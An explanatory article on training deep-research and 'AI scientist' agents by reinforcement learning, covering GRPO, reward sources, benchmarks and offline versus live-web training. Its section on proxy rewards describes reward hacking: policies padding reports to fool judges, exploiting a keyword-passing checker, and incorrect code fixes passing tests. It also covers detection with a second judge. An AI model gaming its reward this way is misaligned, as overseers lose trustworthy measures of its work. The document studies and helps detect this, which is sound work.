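# Reinforcement Learning of Deep-Research and AI-Scientist Agents, 2024–2026

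## What is a research agent, and how does reinforcement learning train one?

A research agent is a language model that answers a research question or carries out a study by using tools such as web search, a browser or a code interpreter over many steps. The most familiar kind, the deep-research agent, searches in several rounds and then writes a long report that cites its sources. Others, which their makers often call "AI scientists", plan studies, propose research ideas or run experiments. Since 2024 researchers have increasingly trained such agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and receives a score, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

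The hard part of training a research agent is scoring its work, because no program can judge the quality of a literature review the way it can check the answer to a sum. Developers therefore use substitute measures, and much of the dispute in this field is about how far to trust them.

### From question to cited report

Before agents, systems that connected a language model to documents typically retrieved once and then wrote once. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model now decides when to search, what to search for, and how to use the results.

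*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) shows one such run. A small open model trained for deep research was asked how "narrow" and "broad" approaches to reporting on corporate social responsibility differ in scope and in the stakeholders they address. The model first wrote a plan that split the question into what companies report and whom they report it to, then searched Google. According to one of the extracts it retrieved, from an economic analysis, the choice between narrow and broad depends partly on normative views about scope and audience. The model reviewed the extracts, marked the useful ones and listed what was missing, chiefly anything on formal reporting standards. It then searched for AA1000, a standard based on consulting stakeholders, and gathered comparisons of two more, GRI (written for a wide audience) and SASB (written for investors). It noted that no source defined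 the two terms outright, judged the material sufficient anyway, and wrote a structured answer with citations attached to individual claims.

A trajectory is the complete record of such an attempt: the reasoning, tool calls, tool results and final output. In this one, the model planned at least four searches but stopped after three. Its answer also cites the economic analysis for the claim that a narrow approach goes with a narrower audience, which is more than the extract supports. The report looks well sourced, so a human or automated grader has to open the citations to find the unsupported claim.

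Shao and colleagues give the model four actions: think, call a tool, cite, and answer. The model's context accumulates the text of each action and anything a tool returns, and the run ends when the model answers. On a benchmark of scientific literature questions, their model averaged 4.3 tool calls and 35.8 citations per answer.

### Imitation first

Careful prompting can make an untrained model behave like this, but Lin and colleagues point out that hand-written workflows adapt badly to tasks their designers did not foresee. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) goes further by training the model to imitate example trajectories, but the model learns only the strategies in the examples and has no way to discover better ones. The usual approach is therefore to use SFT first, so that the model can search and cite competently, and then reinforcement learning.

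For the SFT stage, Shao and colleagues had GPT-5 write trajectories. They discarded those with formatting errors and, where a question had a known short answer, those with the wrong answer, which left about 16,000. Training the model to imitate these took 136 GPU hours, compared with 27,000 for the final reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning straight from the base model improved it greatly, but the resulting model was still worse than one that had first imitated just 5% of the examples.

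### How GRPO turns scores into learning

Most of the work described here uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. The model in training is called the policy. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second model of comparable size alongside the policy to predict how well an attempt should score, so that training can reinforce attempts that beat the prediction. GRPO drops the second model. It samples a group of attempts at the same task and uses their average score as the yardstick. If attempt *i* scores *r*, while the whole group has mean score *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the advantage of that attempt is

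$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose a policy writes four reports on one question, and they score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. The mean is 0.4. The squared deviations average 0.02, so the standard deviation is about 0.14. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) uses this version, which divides by the group size. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Training makes the text of the best report more likely and the text of the worst less likely. The two middle reports have an advantage of 0, so they contribute no gradient.

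GRPO keeps each update small in two ways. Let ρ be a token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. GRPO maximises the smaller of ρ·A and clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A, where A is the advantage and clipping keeps ρ between 1−ε and 1+ε. If ε is 0.2 and A is 1.4, raising ρ above 1.2 does not increase this objective further. GRPO also applies a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from a reference model. The updated policy then makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

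If all four reports had scored 0.4, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group. *RePO* (2025) notes that this happens most with tasks that are far too easy or far too hard. This is a practical nuisance for research agents because each wasted attempt has already used several searches.

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gaps between scores, so scores of 0.39, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.41 give exactly the same advantages as the scores in the example above. If the scorer is a language model whose scores vary by 0.01 between readings of the same output, GRPO will reinforce that noise as strongly as a real difference in quality. Some variants skip the division.

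In the basic form of GRPO, every token of an attempt gets the same advantage, so a poor second query in a good trajectory gets as much credit as a strong first one. The reward in this case is an outcome reward, given only for the final output, whereas a process reward scores intermediate steps, such as a single query. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) lists GRPO, PPO and the older, simpler REINFORCE as the three most common algorithms in deep research.

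### Four places to get a score

**Known answers.** The developer picks questions with short, known answers and rewards the agent when its final answer matches. Researchers call this a verifiable reward, and used one to train Search-R1, an early search agent. The check takes little compute and is hard to game, but it covers only the answer, not whether the agent found it by research or by luck. It also makes mistakes, mostly by rejecting correct answers that are phrased in an unexpected way. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that rule-based checkers almost never pass a wrong mathematical answer but reject 7–14% of the right ones. On general science questions, they reject 42–65% of the right answers.

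**Judges with rubrics.** A judge is a language model that scores outputs, and a rubric is a list of weighted criteria, usually written for one task. If three criteria carry weights of 5, 3 and 2 and a report meets the first and the last, it scores 0.7. This method extends reinforcement learning to long reports, and DR Tulu was trained this way. A judge can confirm that a report mentions a particular trial or compares two methods, but it has more trouble telling whether the comparison is correct. Developers often help it with privileged information, which is material the policy never sees, such as the paper the task came from. The policy loses no reward for faults the rubric doesn't cover. Judges also tend to give too much credit. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared candidate judges with the majority verdict of three frontier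 models. On science questions, GPT-4o-mini gave credit that the majority refused on 19.8% of criteria, and the larger GPT-OSS-120B did so on 5.5%.

**Community records**, such as citations and review scores, show what other researchers valued. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, built about 720,000 pairs of papers matched by field and date, and trained a model to predict which paper in each pair had more citations. That model then scored new research ideas, so the reward for each idea was a forecast of citations. These records are plentiful and require no paid annotators, but they measure attention, which follows truth only loosely. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, studied 228 psychology papers that failed to replicate and estimated that a published failure was associated with an average citation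 decline of only 14%.

**Experiments.** The reward comes from the measured result of running the agent's code, training a model with its proposed method, or testing its hypothesis in a laboratory. The score therefore doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But experiments are slow and expensive, and a successful one doesn't show that the question was worth asking. The measurement can also be faulty. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, in which an automated attacker found incorrect fixes that passed the tests for 28.5% of the sampled tasks.

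### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

All four are proxy rewards, meaning scores that training optimises in place of the quality they are meant to measure. Reward hacking means raising the score without improving that quality. Judge exploitation is reward hacking that works through a judge's errors or biases.

A single inflated score can distort training, as the example with four reports shows. Suppose the worst report, which deserves 0.2, is padded with confident headings that lead the judge to give it 0.6. The scores are now 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, and the advantages are 1, −1, −1 and 1. Training reinforces the padded report as much as the good one and discourages the two decent reports, which previously had advantages of 0, so the next round of attempts will contain more padding.

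The evidence Gupta and Joshi collected suggests that the harm from an error in the reward depends on whether the policy can learn to trigger it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that reward hacking arises whenever reinforcement learning optimises an imperfect proxy, which seems too strong, because every proxy is imperfect and many imperfections do limited damage. In one study, the experimenters flipped the rewards on 40% of the training questions, and a model still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on a mathematics benchmark, against 75.85% with clean rewards. In another, on arithmetic tasks, the checker wrongly passed answers that contained the word "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with a correct checker. A policy can easily learn to use a keyword, but it cannot learn to exploit random noise. Both studies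 used mathematics tasks with clear right answers, and a judge reading a ten-page report gives a policy many more features to exploit than one keyword.

To detect reward hacking during training, researchers score the same outputs with two judges. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 training steps, on tasks unlike those in training, using the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family. If the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's scores fall, the policy is probably learning to exploit the training judge. Constant generosity in the training judge cannot explain this pattern, because it would raise all of that judge's scores by the same amount. But other biases can. For example, if the stronger judge penalizes long answers and training makes answers longer, the two sets of scores may diverge for that reason instead.

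### What a held-out gain is worth

A held-out evaluation uses tasks, judges, experts or experiments that were not used in training. When Shao and colleagues skipped the imitation stage, the policy reached a higher training reward than with the standard recipe but scored much lower on outside benchmarks, so choosing a model by training reward alone would have selected the worse one.

The weakest held-out evidence comes from using the training judge to score new tasks. This can show that the policy learned something that applies beyond its training questions, but a policy that has learned the judge's weaknesses will exploit them on new questions too.

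A stronger judge, preferably from another developer, catches errors peculiar to the training judge. Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 for this purpose, but called it "not ground truth". Its members agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another. Adding more judges helps only to a limited extent because models tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine frontier judges are worth about two independent votes. Many deep-research benchmarks offer this same level of evidence because a model does the grading, even though people wrote or verified the rubrics.

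Human experts rank higher because they know things that no rubric lists and had no part in shaping the policy. But they are also influenced by fluent writing, and when they read a proposed study, they can only predict whether it would work.

An experiment settles that question for the one setting it tests, so it ranks highest, provided the agent cannot tamper with the measurement. Tong and colleagues' trained model won most comparisons judged by a panel of language models, but they acknowledge that nobody had tested its ideas by experiment. The ranking is based on the kinds of error that can go undetected and ignores sample size, so three experts with a mild preference may well provide less information than a strong judge reading a thousand reports.

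### Chronology, 2024 to 2026

A paper about mathematics introduced GRPO in February 2024. That August, Sakana AI presented The AI Scientist, which produced whole machine learning papers by prompting existing models, with no reinforcement learning of its own. The Tülu 3 project coined the term "verifiable rewards" in November, and in January 2025 DeepSeek-R1 popularized combining these rewards with GRPO.

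OpenAI released its deep research product in February 2025. Search-R1 followed in March, and later open search agents adopted its approach of training on short questions with known answers. During the year, other groups began to use rubrics as rewards. The DR Tulu team applied them to long reports with citations in November, and *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) applied them to research plans in December.

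In March 2026 Tong and colleagues trained a model to propose ideas, using citations as the underlying signal. Later papers focused on the judges. Mahmoud and colleagues published measurements of reward hacking in May, a testbed with planted judge biases came out in June, and *Rubric Dropout* proposed a countermeasure in August. Gupta and Joshi surveyed this work in October. Of the 46 studies they found that trained a policy, 44 used a model from Alibaba's Qwen family and most dealt with mathematics. They found no study that examined, during training, what goes wrong when the scorer has to check a long multi-step task.

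## What did training on short questions with known answers achieve?

Most open research agents of 2025 learned to search by answering questions with short, known answers, such as "Who defined the functions of management as POSDCORB?" (Luther Gulick). This training made small models much better at finding facts. It helped less with long reports. Two of the best-known agents trained this way wrote very poor ones, although the comparison that found this has several flaws.

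### From question to score

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) set the pattern for this training. The model reasons in text and, when it lacks a fact, writes a query between two markers. The program pauses the model, searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, pastes in the three best passages and lets it continue. The attempt ends when the model answers or runs out of actions. An answer that exactly matches the known one earns a reward of 1, and anything else earns 0.

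Exact match is strict: "Luther Halsey Gulick" would earn 0. In *R1-Searcher*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used word overlap, known as the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{shared words}}{\text{words in the model's answer} + \text{words in the known answer}}$$

If the known answer is "Luther Gulick", the response "Luther Halsey Gulick" shares two words with it and gets an F1 score of 4/5, or 0.8. But "Luther Gulick or Henri Fayol" scores 4/7, or 0.57, so a model can collect part of the reward by naming two people. According to the survey *Deep Research* (2025), another early agent, DeepResearcher, combined the F1 score with a check on the output's format. A third option is to have a judge compare the response with the known answer, which allows for paraphrase, but the judge can make errors.

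A model can't learn that searching helps if it never searches, so Song and colleagues began with a short training stage on 350 questions. The model earned 0.5 for searching at least once and 0.5 for correct formatting, whether or not its answer was right. In the second stage, they replaced the search reward with the answer's F1 score and deducted 2 for a formatting error, twice the reward for a perfect answer.

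### Why training skips the retrieved text

A search agent's trajectory contains both text the model wrote and text the search engine returned. If training applied to every token, as it normally does, a correct answer would also train the model to produce the Wikipedia passages it had just read.

Jin and colleagues compute the training objective only over tokens the model wrote, masking those the search engine returned. The retrieved passages stay in the context, so the model still learns what to do after reading them. With masking, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 0.431 on seven question sets, against 0.343 without it. A model from the same family with a single round of retrieval and no such training scored 0.304, so most of the method's advantage over this baseline depends on masking.

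### Gains on multi-step questions

Several of these seven sets contain multi-step questions, which require facts from more than one page. Jin and colleagues trained on two sets and kept the other five for testing. The 7B agent outscored single-round retrieval by an average of about 0.13 on each group, so what it learned was not specific to the training sets. Answers were scored by string comparison, so fluent writing could not have inflated the scores.

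Reinforcement learning without a search engine raised the average from 0.181 to 0.276, so better searching does not account for all of the improvement over the original model. This gain probably came in part from the model learning to give the bare answers that exact match accepts. Accuracy on the hardest set, Musique, stayed low at 0.196.

Song and colleagues found a less even pattern when they compared their agent with ReARTeR, a method that explores many solution paths before answering. Both used the same Llama model, and GPT-4o-mini checked their answers against the known ones. On the two question sets used in training, the agent's accuracy was 0.746 against ReARTeR's 0.434, and 0.628 against 0.364. On the two unseen sets the gaps were much smaller, at 0.544 against 0.484 and 0.282 against 0.252. Much of the agent's skill therefore seems tied to the kinds of question it practised on.

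### Prompt, reward and algorithm

In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the company Meituan rebuilt Search-R1 and changed its parts one at a time. Their version scored 0.403, compared with the 0.431 reported by Jin and colleagues. The researchers published one score per setting, with no repeated runs, so the 0.028 gap is a useful guide to how much results can vary when the recipe is nominally the same.

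The original prompt told the model to reason before every action. Dropping that instruction raised accuracy from 0.403 to 0.422, which is within the gap. The behaviour during training is better evidence. With the instruction in place, the model produced more and more empty or repetitive reasoning blocks, and then its performance collapsed. In one example, the agent was asked when the first Curious George book appeared. It retrieved a passage giving 1941, then repeated "1941" in successive reasoning blocks instead of answering. The dataset's answer was 1939, so the agent would have received no reward even if it had reported its source correctly.

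Using the F1 score as the reward produced a worse agent than using exact match (0.391 against 0.422), even when the researchers measured performance by F1. When training collapsed, the agent answered fewer questions, but its accuracy on those it answered held steady. The researchers attribute this to a missing answer earning the same zero as a wrong one. That explanation is incomplete, because exact match also gives zero in both cases and was more stable. Deducting 0.1 for never searching and 0.1 for never answering stopped the collapse and raised accuracy to 0.429.

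REINFORCE reached 0.437, GRPO 0.433 and PPO 0.422, which is too close to rank them. The agents differed more in how often they searched. The PPO agent searched about twice on every question, while the REINFORCE agent searched about once on simple questions and 1.7 times on multi-step ones. GRPO often collapsed, as Jin and colleagues had seen late in their training.

The best combination scored 0.442, clearly above the researchers' own rebuilt version but only 0.011 above the figure Jin and colleagues published.

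### Harder questions

Deep research takes more than one or two searches, and later projects got agents to search longer largely by changing the questions. *WebSailor-V2* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab and several universities, generates its questions automatically. Its program starts from one entity, explores the web to build a dense network of linked facts, and writes questions that require following some of those links. It also replaces names with vague descriptions, such as "the mathematician who generalized this result", and adds plausible false details that the agent has to rule out.

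The scores reported before and after reinforcement learning separate its effect from that of the imitation stage. On BrowseComp, an OpenAI benchmark of facts that are hard to find, accuracy rose from 24.4% to 35.3%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written academic questions, it rose from 23.9% to 30.6%. On both benchmarks, a judge compared the answers with known ones.

Li and colleagues also counted how often at least one of three attempts succeeded. By this measure the gain was 7.5 points on BrowseComp but only 2.9 on GAIA, an easier benchmark, where single-attempt accuracy had risen by 8.1. On easier questions, reinforcement learning mostly made the model more consistent at things it could already do. The team trained both in a simulated environment and on the live web, and after trying many algorithms concluded that the data and a stable environment probably mattered more than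 the choice of algorithm. Training directly on BrowseComp's test questions gave worse results than training on the generated ones. The team suspects that the human-written set was too small and too inconsistent to learn from.

Even the 32B version of ASearcher, another 2025 project aimed at long searches, scored 5.2% on BrowseComp in their comparison. Tongyi DeepResearch, from the same Alibaba lab as WebSailor-V2, reached 43.4%, according to the *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025). Before imitation, its developers added a stage of further next-word training on large amounts of synthetic agent data, so its lead over WebSailor-V2 may owe little to reinforcement learning.

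### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (February 2025) attributes the Deep Research agent's ability to plan and carry out searches to end-to-end reinforcement learning on hard browsing and reasoning tasks. The *Deep Research System Card* (2025) adds that the model was an early version of o3 and that its training tasks ranged from questions with known answers to open-ended ones with rubrics. A reasoning model graded both kinds. OpenAI was therefore using rubrics to train a research agent well before open projects did so for long reports.

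The card does not give the number of training tasks or the share of each kind, so outsiders cannot tell how much the short questions contributed. It does show that known answers can go out of date, a problem that also affects training. In a test on facts about people, some of the agent's apparent errors were correct because the test set was outdated. The product's leads, Isa Fulford and Josh Tobin, argued for training on the whole task in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*, but they discussed the general approach, not the mix of rewards.

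Within a year, open agents came close to OpenAI's deep research on questions with short answers. Li and colleagues list it at 51.5% on BrowseComp, ahead of both Alibaba agents, and at 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, behind both.

### Do the gains carry over to long reports?

Shao and colleagues, who trained their DR Tulu agent on long reports, tested other agents on four long-report benchmarks. Judges scored the reports against rubrics that people had written or checked. HealthBench deducts points for harmful statements, so its scores can be negative.

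| System | ScholarQA (science) | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASearcher-7B | 26.9 | −13.0 | 19.4 | 7.8 | 10.3 |
| Search-R1-7B | 22.2 | −0.1 | 27.9 | 9.5 | 14.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, one search | 40.4 | 16.5 | 56.1 | 33.3 | 36.5 |
| WebExplorer-8B | 42.5 | 33.7 | 64.8 | 36.7 | 44.4 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 46.5 | 46.2 | 66.7 | 40.6 | 50.0 |
| OpenAI deep research | 79.6 | 53.8 | 79.2 | 46.9 | 64.9 |

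The general-purpose model in the third row had no research training. It read ten results from one Google search, wrote its answer, and scored more than twice as high as Search-R1 and ASearcher.

OpenAI's product scored far higher than the open agents in the table, but GPT-5 with an ordinary search tool did about as well as that product, averaging 65.8. Shao and colleagues ran some of the tests of proprietary systems on only 100 questions, and OpenAI has since released newer models, so the figures are a poor measure of the current gap between proprietary and open agents.

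Missing citations explain part of the pattern. The ScholarQA score averages four parts, two of which measure citations. None of the open agents in the table cites its sources, so each gets zero on those two parts. This accounts for most of the ScholarQA gap between Tongyi DeepResearch and OpenAI's product. On the two content parts, Tongyi scored 89.5 and 96.4, against 91.5 and 95.6 for OpenAI. But missing citations cannot explain why the plain Qwen3-8B setup beat Search-R1 and ASearcher, because it gives no citations either.

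Answer length probably explains more. On ScholarQA, Search-R1 covered 9.7% of the rubric content and ASearcher 13.7%, against 69.2% for plain Qwen3-8B. ASearcher scored 94.0 for precision, which suggests that its answers were relevant but very short. Short answers would be expected from agents whose training rewarded answers of a few words, even though Shao and colleagues instructed them to write full reports. Output format made a large difference for another agent, WebThinker-32B, whose report-writing mode made its answers 48 times longer on ScholarQA and raised its average over the four benchmarks from 28.9 to 50.2.

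Shao and colleagues also did not test Qwen2.5-7B, the model Search-R1 started from, which is older than Qwen3-8B. Their scores therefore show that Search-R1 writes poor reports, but not that its training made it worse at writing them.

Training on short questions does not always lead to poor reports. WebExplorer and Tongyi DeepResearch were also trained mainly on short questions, and both beat plain Qwen3-8B, although Tongyi is a larger model. Li and colleagues reported that WebSailor-V2 scored 47.7 on DeepResearch Bench, compared with 46.5 for OpenAI and 49.7 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research agent. Tongyi's score of 40.6 on the same benchmark may understate its ability, because Shao and colleagues replaced the model that summarises web pages for it with the small Qwen3-8B.

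Better-controlled evidence comes from the imitation stage of DR Tulu, which used the same base model throughout. When Shao and colleagues removed the long-report examples and kept only the short-answer ones, scores fell substantially on all the long-report benchmarks. Removing the short-answer examples instead barely changed those scores. The later reinforcement learning used only long-report tasks, but average accuracy on short questions rose from 58.0% to 61.3%.

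## Does an agent need the live web during training?

Search-R1 trained its agent to search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia instead of the live web. WebSailor-V2 used a simulated environment to try out algorithms quickly and cheaply, then used the live web for the final training run.

An agent can apparently learn to search without the live web when the questions have short answers. In the best-controlled comparison, training on a local copy of Wikipedia lowered accuracy by less than two points. Some other comparisons favor the live web and some favor offline training, but most are inconclusive because they change much more than the environment. Almost none of the evidence involves long reports.

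### What the agent searches

With a live search service, the training program sends the agent's query to a commercial provider and gives the agent the titles, snippets and links that come back. A second service fetches any page the agent requests. In *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) also had a small model read each page and return only a brief answer to the agent's question about it, so that long pages didn't fill the agent's context.

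A fixed local corpus replaces the search provider with a database. Software converts each document into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and returns the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's. Search-R1's copy of Wikipedia is the standard example.

A frozen web snapshot works the same way on a much larger and messier collection. *DeepResearchGym* (Ning, Coelho and colleagues, 2025) indexes about 87 million English pages from ClueWeb22, a crawl of frequently visited sites, and over 180 million documents from a late-2024 crawl. It also keeps the text of every page, so a reader can check a citation even if the original site has changed. *LiteResearcher* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses a snapshot built around the training questions. A model wrote questions from sources such as Wikipedia and BBC articles, and the team then searched the live web for pages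 related to each question and stored them, about 32 million pages in total.

The fourth option is a language model that imitates a search engine. *ZeroSearch* (2025) fine-tuned a model to write search results. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen team, 2026) trained models to predict how seven kinds of environment respond to an agent, using more than 10 million recorded interactions. To train search agents, the team used one of these models to simulate the search engine in 1,000 invented worlds. Each world has a database of a few hundred made-up facts, such as a ranking of the 2029 smartphone market with real brands and nonexistent phones.

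*SearchGym* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) also uses invented facts but keeps an ordinary search index. A program generates a network of fictional people, places and organisations, and a language model writes a Wikipedia-style page for each of about 3,600 entries. The agent gets the same pages every time, whereas a simulator writes new results for each search.

### Cost, speed and repeatability

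Fees for live search grow with the length of training. Li, Qu and colleagues' agents made 73.2 million tool calls, which would have cost between $59,000 and $243,000 at commercial prices. A local search took about 0.15 seconds, compared with 1.5 to 2 seconds for a commercial one, and a local page read took 0.17 seconds, compared with 7.9 seconds. For a smaller project, Zhang and colleagues estimate that one pass through 30,000 questions, with eight attempts at each, requires about 720,000 searches and costs over $500.

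Live services can also fail during training. GRPO launches many attempts at once, and Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) warn in *OffSeeker* that such bursts can hit a provider's rate limits. An agent whose search fails for this reason may lose reward through no fault of its own.

These fee comparisons leave out some costs of local environments. Someone has to collect, store and index the pages, and a simulator needs the computing power to run a large model for every search. The Qwen team's larger simulator has 397 billion parameters.

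An index also has the advantage of returning the same results for the same query. Live results change over time, so two agents trained a month apart train on slightly different tasks. A simulator's weights stay fixed, but it may generate different results for the same query.

### Leaked and missing answers

An agent can earn its reward without doing any research if the answer is too easy to find. When developers train on a public question set, the live web may contain a page with both the question and its answer. Generated questions have a similar problem, because the page used to write the question usually states the answer in nearly the same words. Li, Qu and colleagues delete that page from their corpus, which forces the agent to find the answer elsewhere. On the live web, developers would have to block the page's address, which would not block copies at other addresses.

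The model may also have memorized the answer during its original training, which is why Zhang and colleagues and the Qwen team use invented facts. A simulator can also give the answer away too early, because it needs the answer to write pages that contain it. The Qwen team read their simulator's reasoning and found that it checked for this when the agent's query was off topic.

A local corpus can instead lack the answer or, as with the Curious George question, contain a different one. Zhang and colleagues blame such mismatches for a collapse in Search-R1's training after about 160 steps. That can't be the whole explanation, because small penalties were enough to stop a similar collapse when other researchers rebuilt Search-R1.

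To prevent mismatches, Zhang and colleagues wrote 15 test queries for each link in their network of facts and kept the link only if at least five queries retrieved the right page. Every question in SearchGym therefore has an answer that the agent can find. Real research questions may have no such answer, and an agent trained only on answerable questions gets no practice at concluding that the evidence isn't there.

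### The one matched test

In *ProMMSearchAgent*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images, such as which landmark a photograph shows, and varied only the search environment. Both copies made one pass through the same questions with the same rewards. One sent its text searches to a local 2025 edition of Wikipedia, and the other to Google through a paid service.

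On five benchmarks, the locally trained copy of the agent averaged 48.83%, and the Google-trained copy scored 1.88 points more. The team reported only one result for each copy, so this gap could be chance. Local tool calls took 457 seconds in total, and live ones took 6,018 seconds, about 13 times as long. These times don't include the rest of training. Both copies used the same stored results for image searches, so the test covers only text search.

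Yan and colleagues also tested how much the search engine matters after training. They took 246 questions on which the agent had searched for text, kept its queries unchanged, and swapped the search results. The agent answered 64.1% correctly with Google's results and 56.1% with local ones. The two tests use different questions, but together they suggest that a live search engine matters more during use than during training. Wikipedia lacks some of the facts, but an agent can still learn from it how to write good queries.

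The reward may have helped keep the training gap small. The agent received a fifth of its reward for correctly deciding whether to search, so it could learn something even from questions whose answers weren't in Wikipedia. An agent rewarded only for correct answers might lose more from an incomplete corpus.

### Why the other comparisons disagree

The table compares Yan and colleagues' result with the others. "Offline" means the agent did not use the live web during training. The averages over nine benchmarks come from Zhang and colleagues' published scores.

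| Comparison | Same starting model? | Same training questions? | Trained offline | Trained on live web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues: Wikipedia against Google, five benchmarks | Yes | Yes | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues: two versions of ASearcher, nine benchmarks | Yes | Not stated | 51.7 | 50.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues: SearchGym against ASearcher, nine benchmarks | Yes | No | 55.7 | 50.4 |
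| *Qwen-AgentWorld*: simulator against live search, WideSearch | Yes | No | 50.3 | 45.6 |
| Li, Qu and colleagues: LiteResearcher against AgentCPM-Explore, GAIA | Not stated | No | 71.3 | 63.9 |
| Wan and colleagues: three offline agents against five live ones, ten benchmarks | No | No | 18.8 to 50.9 | 56.6 to 71.1 |

Wan and colleagues conclude from the last row that live search during training substantially improves performance. But most of the agents come from different projects, which used different questions, rewards, algorithms and amounts of training. DeepResearcher, one of the live agents, trained for 34 steps, while Wan and colleagues' own agent trained for 320.

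Their own experiments show how much these other choices matter. Their first agent averaged 61.4 and their final one 71.1, although both trained on the live web. That difference is larger than the gap between Search-R1, the best offline agent in the comparison, and DeepResearcher, the weakest live one.

They made four changes to get there. The first was to replace the F1 reward with a judge that compared the agent's answer with the known one. This worked much better, and a cheap judge was good enough: it agreed with the stronger model used for testing 97.6% of the time. (Rewarding correct formatting made almost no difference.)

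The second change was to replace GRPO with RLOO, which compares each attempt with the average of the other attempts at the same question and discards the batch after one update. GRPO usually reuses a batch for several updates, so the later updates train on attempts from an older version of the policy. Li, Qu and colleagues found a similar effect in their local environment, scoring 68.9% on GAIA with one update per batch and 66.8% when they reused batches. The effect appeared both on the live web and offline, so it probably doesn't depend on the environment.

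Third, Wan and colleagues removed 62% of the original training questions as low quality, ran 256 attempts at each question, and kept only those the agent sometimes got right but usually got wrong. Finally, they let the agent continue after a malformed tool call during testing, which raised the average from 69.9 to 71.1. They ran most of the training experiments three times, so these findings are better supported than the one about the live web.

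Released agents can also score very differently when different researchers test them on the same question set. On 2Wiki, Wan and colleagues measured 17.6 for ZeroSearch and 78.4 for Search-R1. Zhang and colleagues tested several versions of each and got 35 to 42 for ZeroSearch and 36 to 57 for Search-R1. Because the gap between the two agents varies so much, these scores are poor evidence for claims about training environments.

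SearchGym's results suggest that an agent doesn't need the live web during training. Zhang and colleagues report an average relative gain of 10.6%, or about five points, over the web-trained version of ASearcher. However, seven of the nine benchmarks used a 2018 copy of Wikipedia as the search engine during testing. On the two that used the live web, GAIA and xbench-DeepSearch, SearchGym's agent led by 3.9 and 17 points.

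The SearchGym agent also practised on different questions, starting with easy ones and moving on to harder ones. When Zhang and colleagues mixed all the questions from the start, their agent lost about five points on their own average, as much as its lead over ASearcher. The order of the questions could therefore account for the whole advantage.

ASearcher's two versions make a fairer comparison because they come from the same project and starting model. The locally trained version scored 1.3 points higher on average. The version trained on the live web led by 12.6 points on GAIA, and the local one led by 11 points on xbench-DeepSearch. The average difference is more reliable than either of these gaps, because the tests are small. GAIA has only 103 questions, so a 12.6-point gap is about two standard errors, and xbench-DeepSearch is about the same size.

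### What a simulator can teach

The Qwen team compared an agent trained in a simulator with one trained on the live web. Both started from the same model and were tested on WideSearch, but they trained on different questions because the simulator's questions concern invented worlds. WideSearch asks an agent to collect facts from the web into a table, and the score reflects how many cells are right. The model scored 34.0 before reinforcement learning. Within the first 60 training steps, the simulator-trained agent reached 50.3 and the live-trained agent 45.6.

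Both agents cut their searches from about five per task to about 3.5. The agent trained in the simulator went from opening 2.5 pages per task to 4, while the one trained on the live web dropped to 1.5.

This is because the team told the simulator to write snippets that "tease information without fully answering", so the agent had to open pages to get the facts. Real snippets often answer the question, and the agent trained on the live web learned to stop at the snippet. That saves time when finding one date, but it seems to hurt when filling in a large table.

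The experiment therefore compares a deliberately difficult search engine with an ordinary one, and the difficulty may matter more than the simulation. Developers could test this by shortening the snippets from a real search engine. A related experiment on agents that operate software tools supports this explanation. Training in the simulator without special instructions lowered the score on one benchmark from 32.4 to 31.5, but training with instructions that added obstacles and more detail to the simulator raised it to 36.1.

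The simulator can be useful without being realistic. On the team's own benchmark, it scored 37.8 out of 100 for imitating search results, its lowest score across seven domains, although no other model did better. An agent trained with the simulator learns when to rephrase a query and when to open a page, and those habits carry over even when every fact in training was false.

### Real pages in a local index

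LiteResearcher stays closer to the web than SearchGym or the Qwen simulator because its index holds real pages. Its 4-billion-parameter agent beat AgentCPM-Explore, a live-trained agent of the same size, on all eight benchmarks in Li, Qu and colleagues' comparison. The margin was 7.4 points on GAIA but only 0.4 on Frames. Its lead on the English and Chinese versions of BrowseComp depended on a memory aid that summarises earlier steps when the context fills up. Without it, LiteResearcher scored 20.3 and 28.4, behind AgentCPM-Explore's 24.1 and 29.1.

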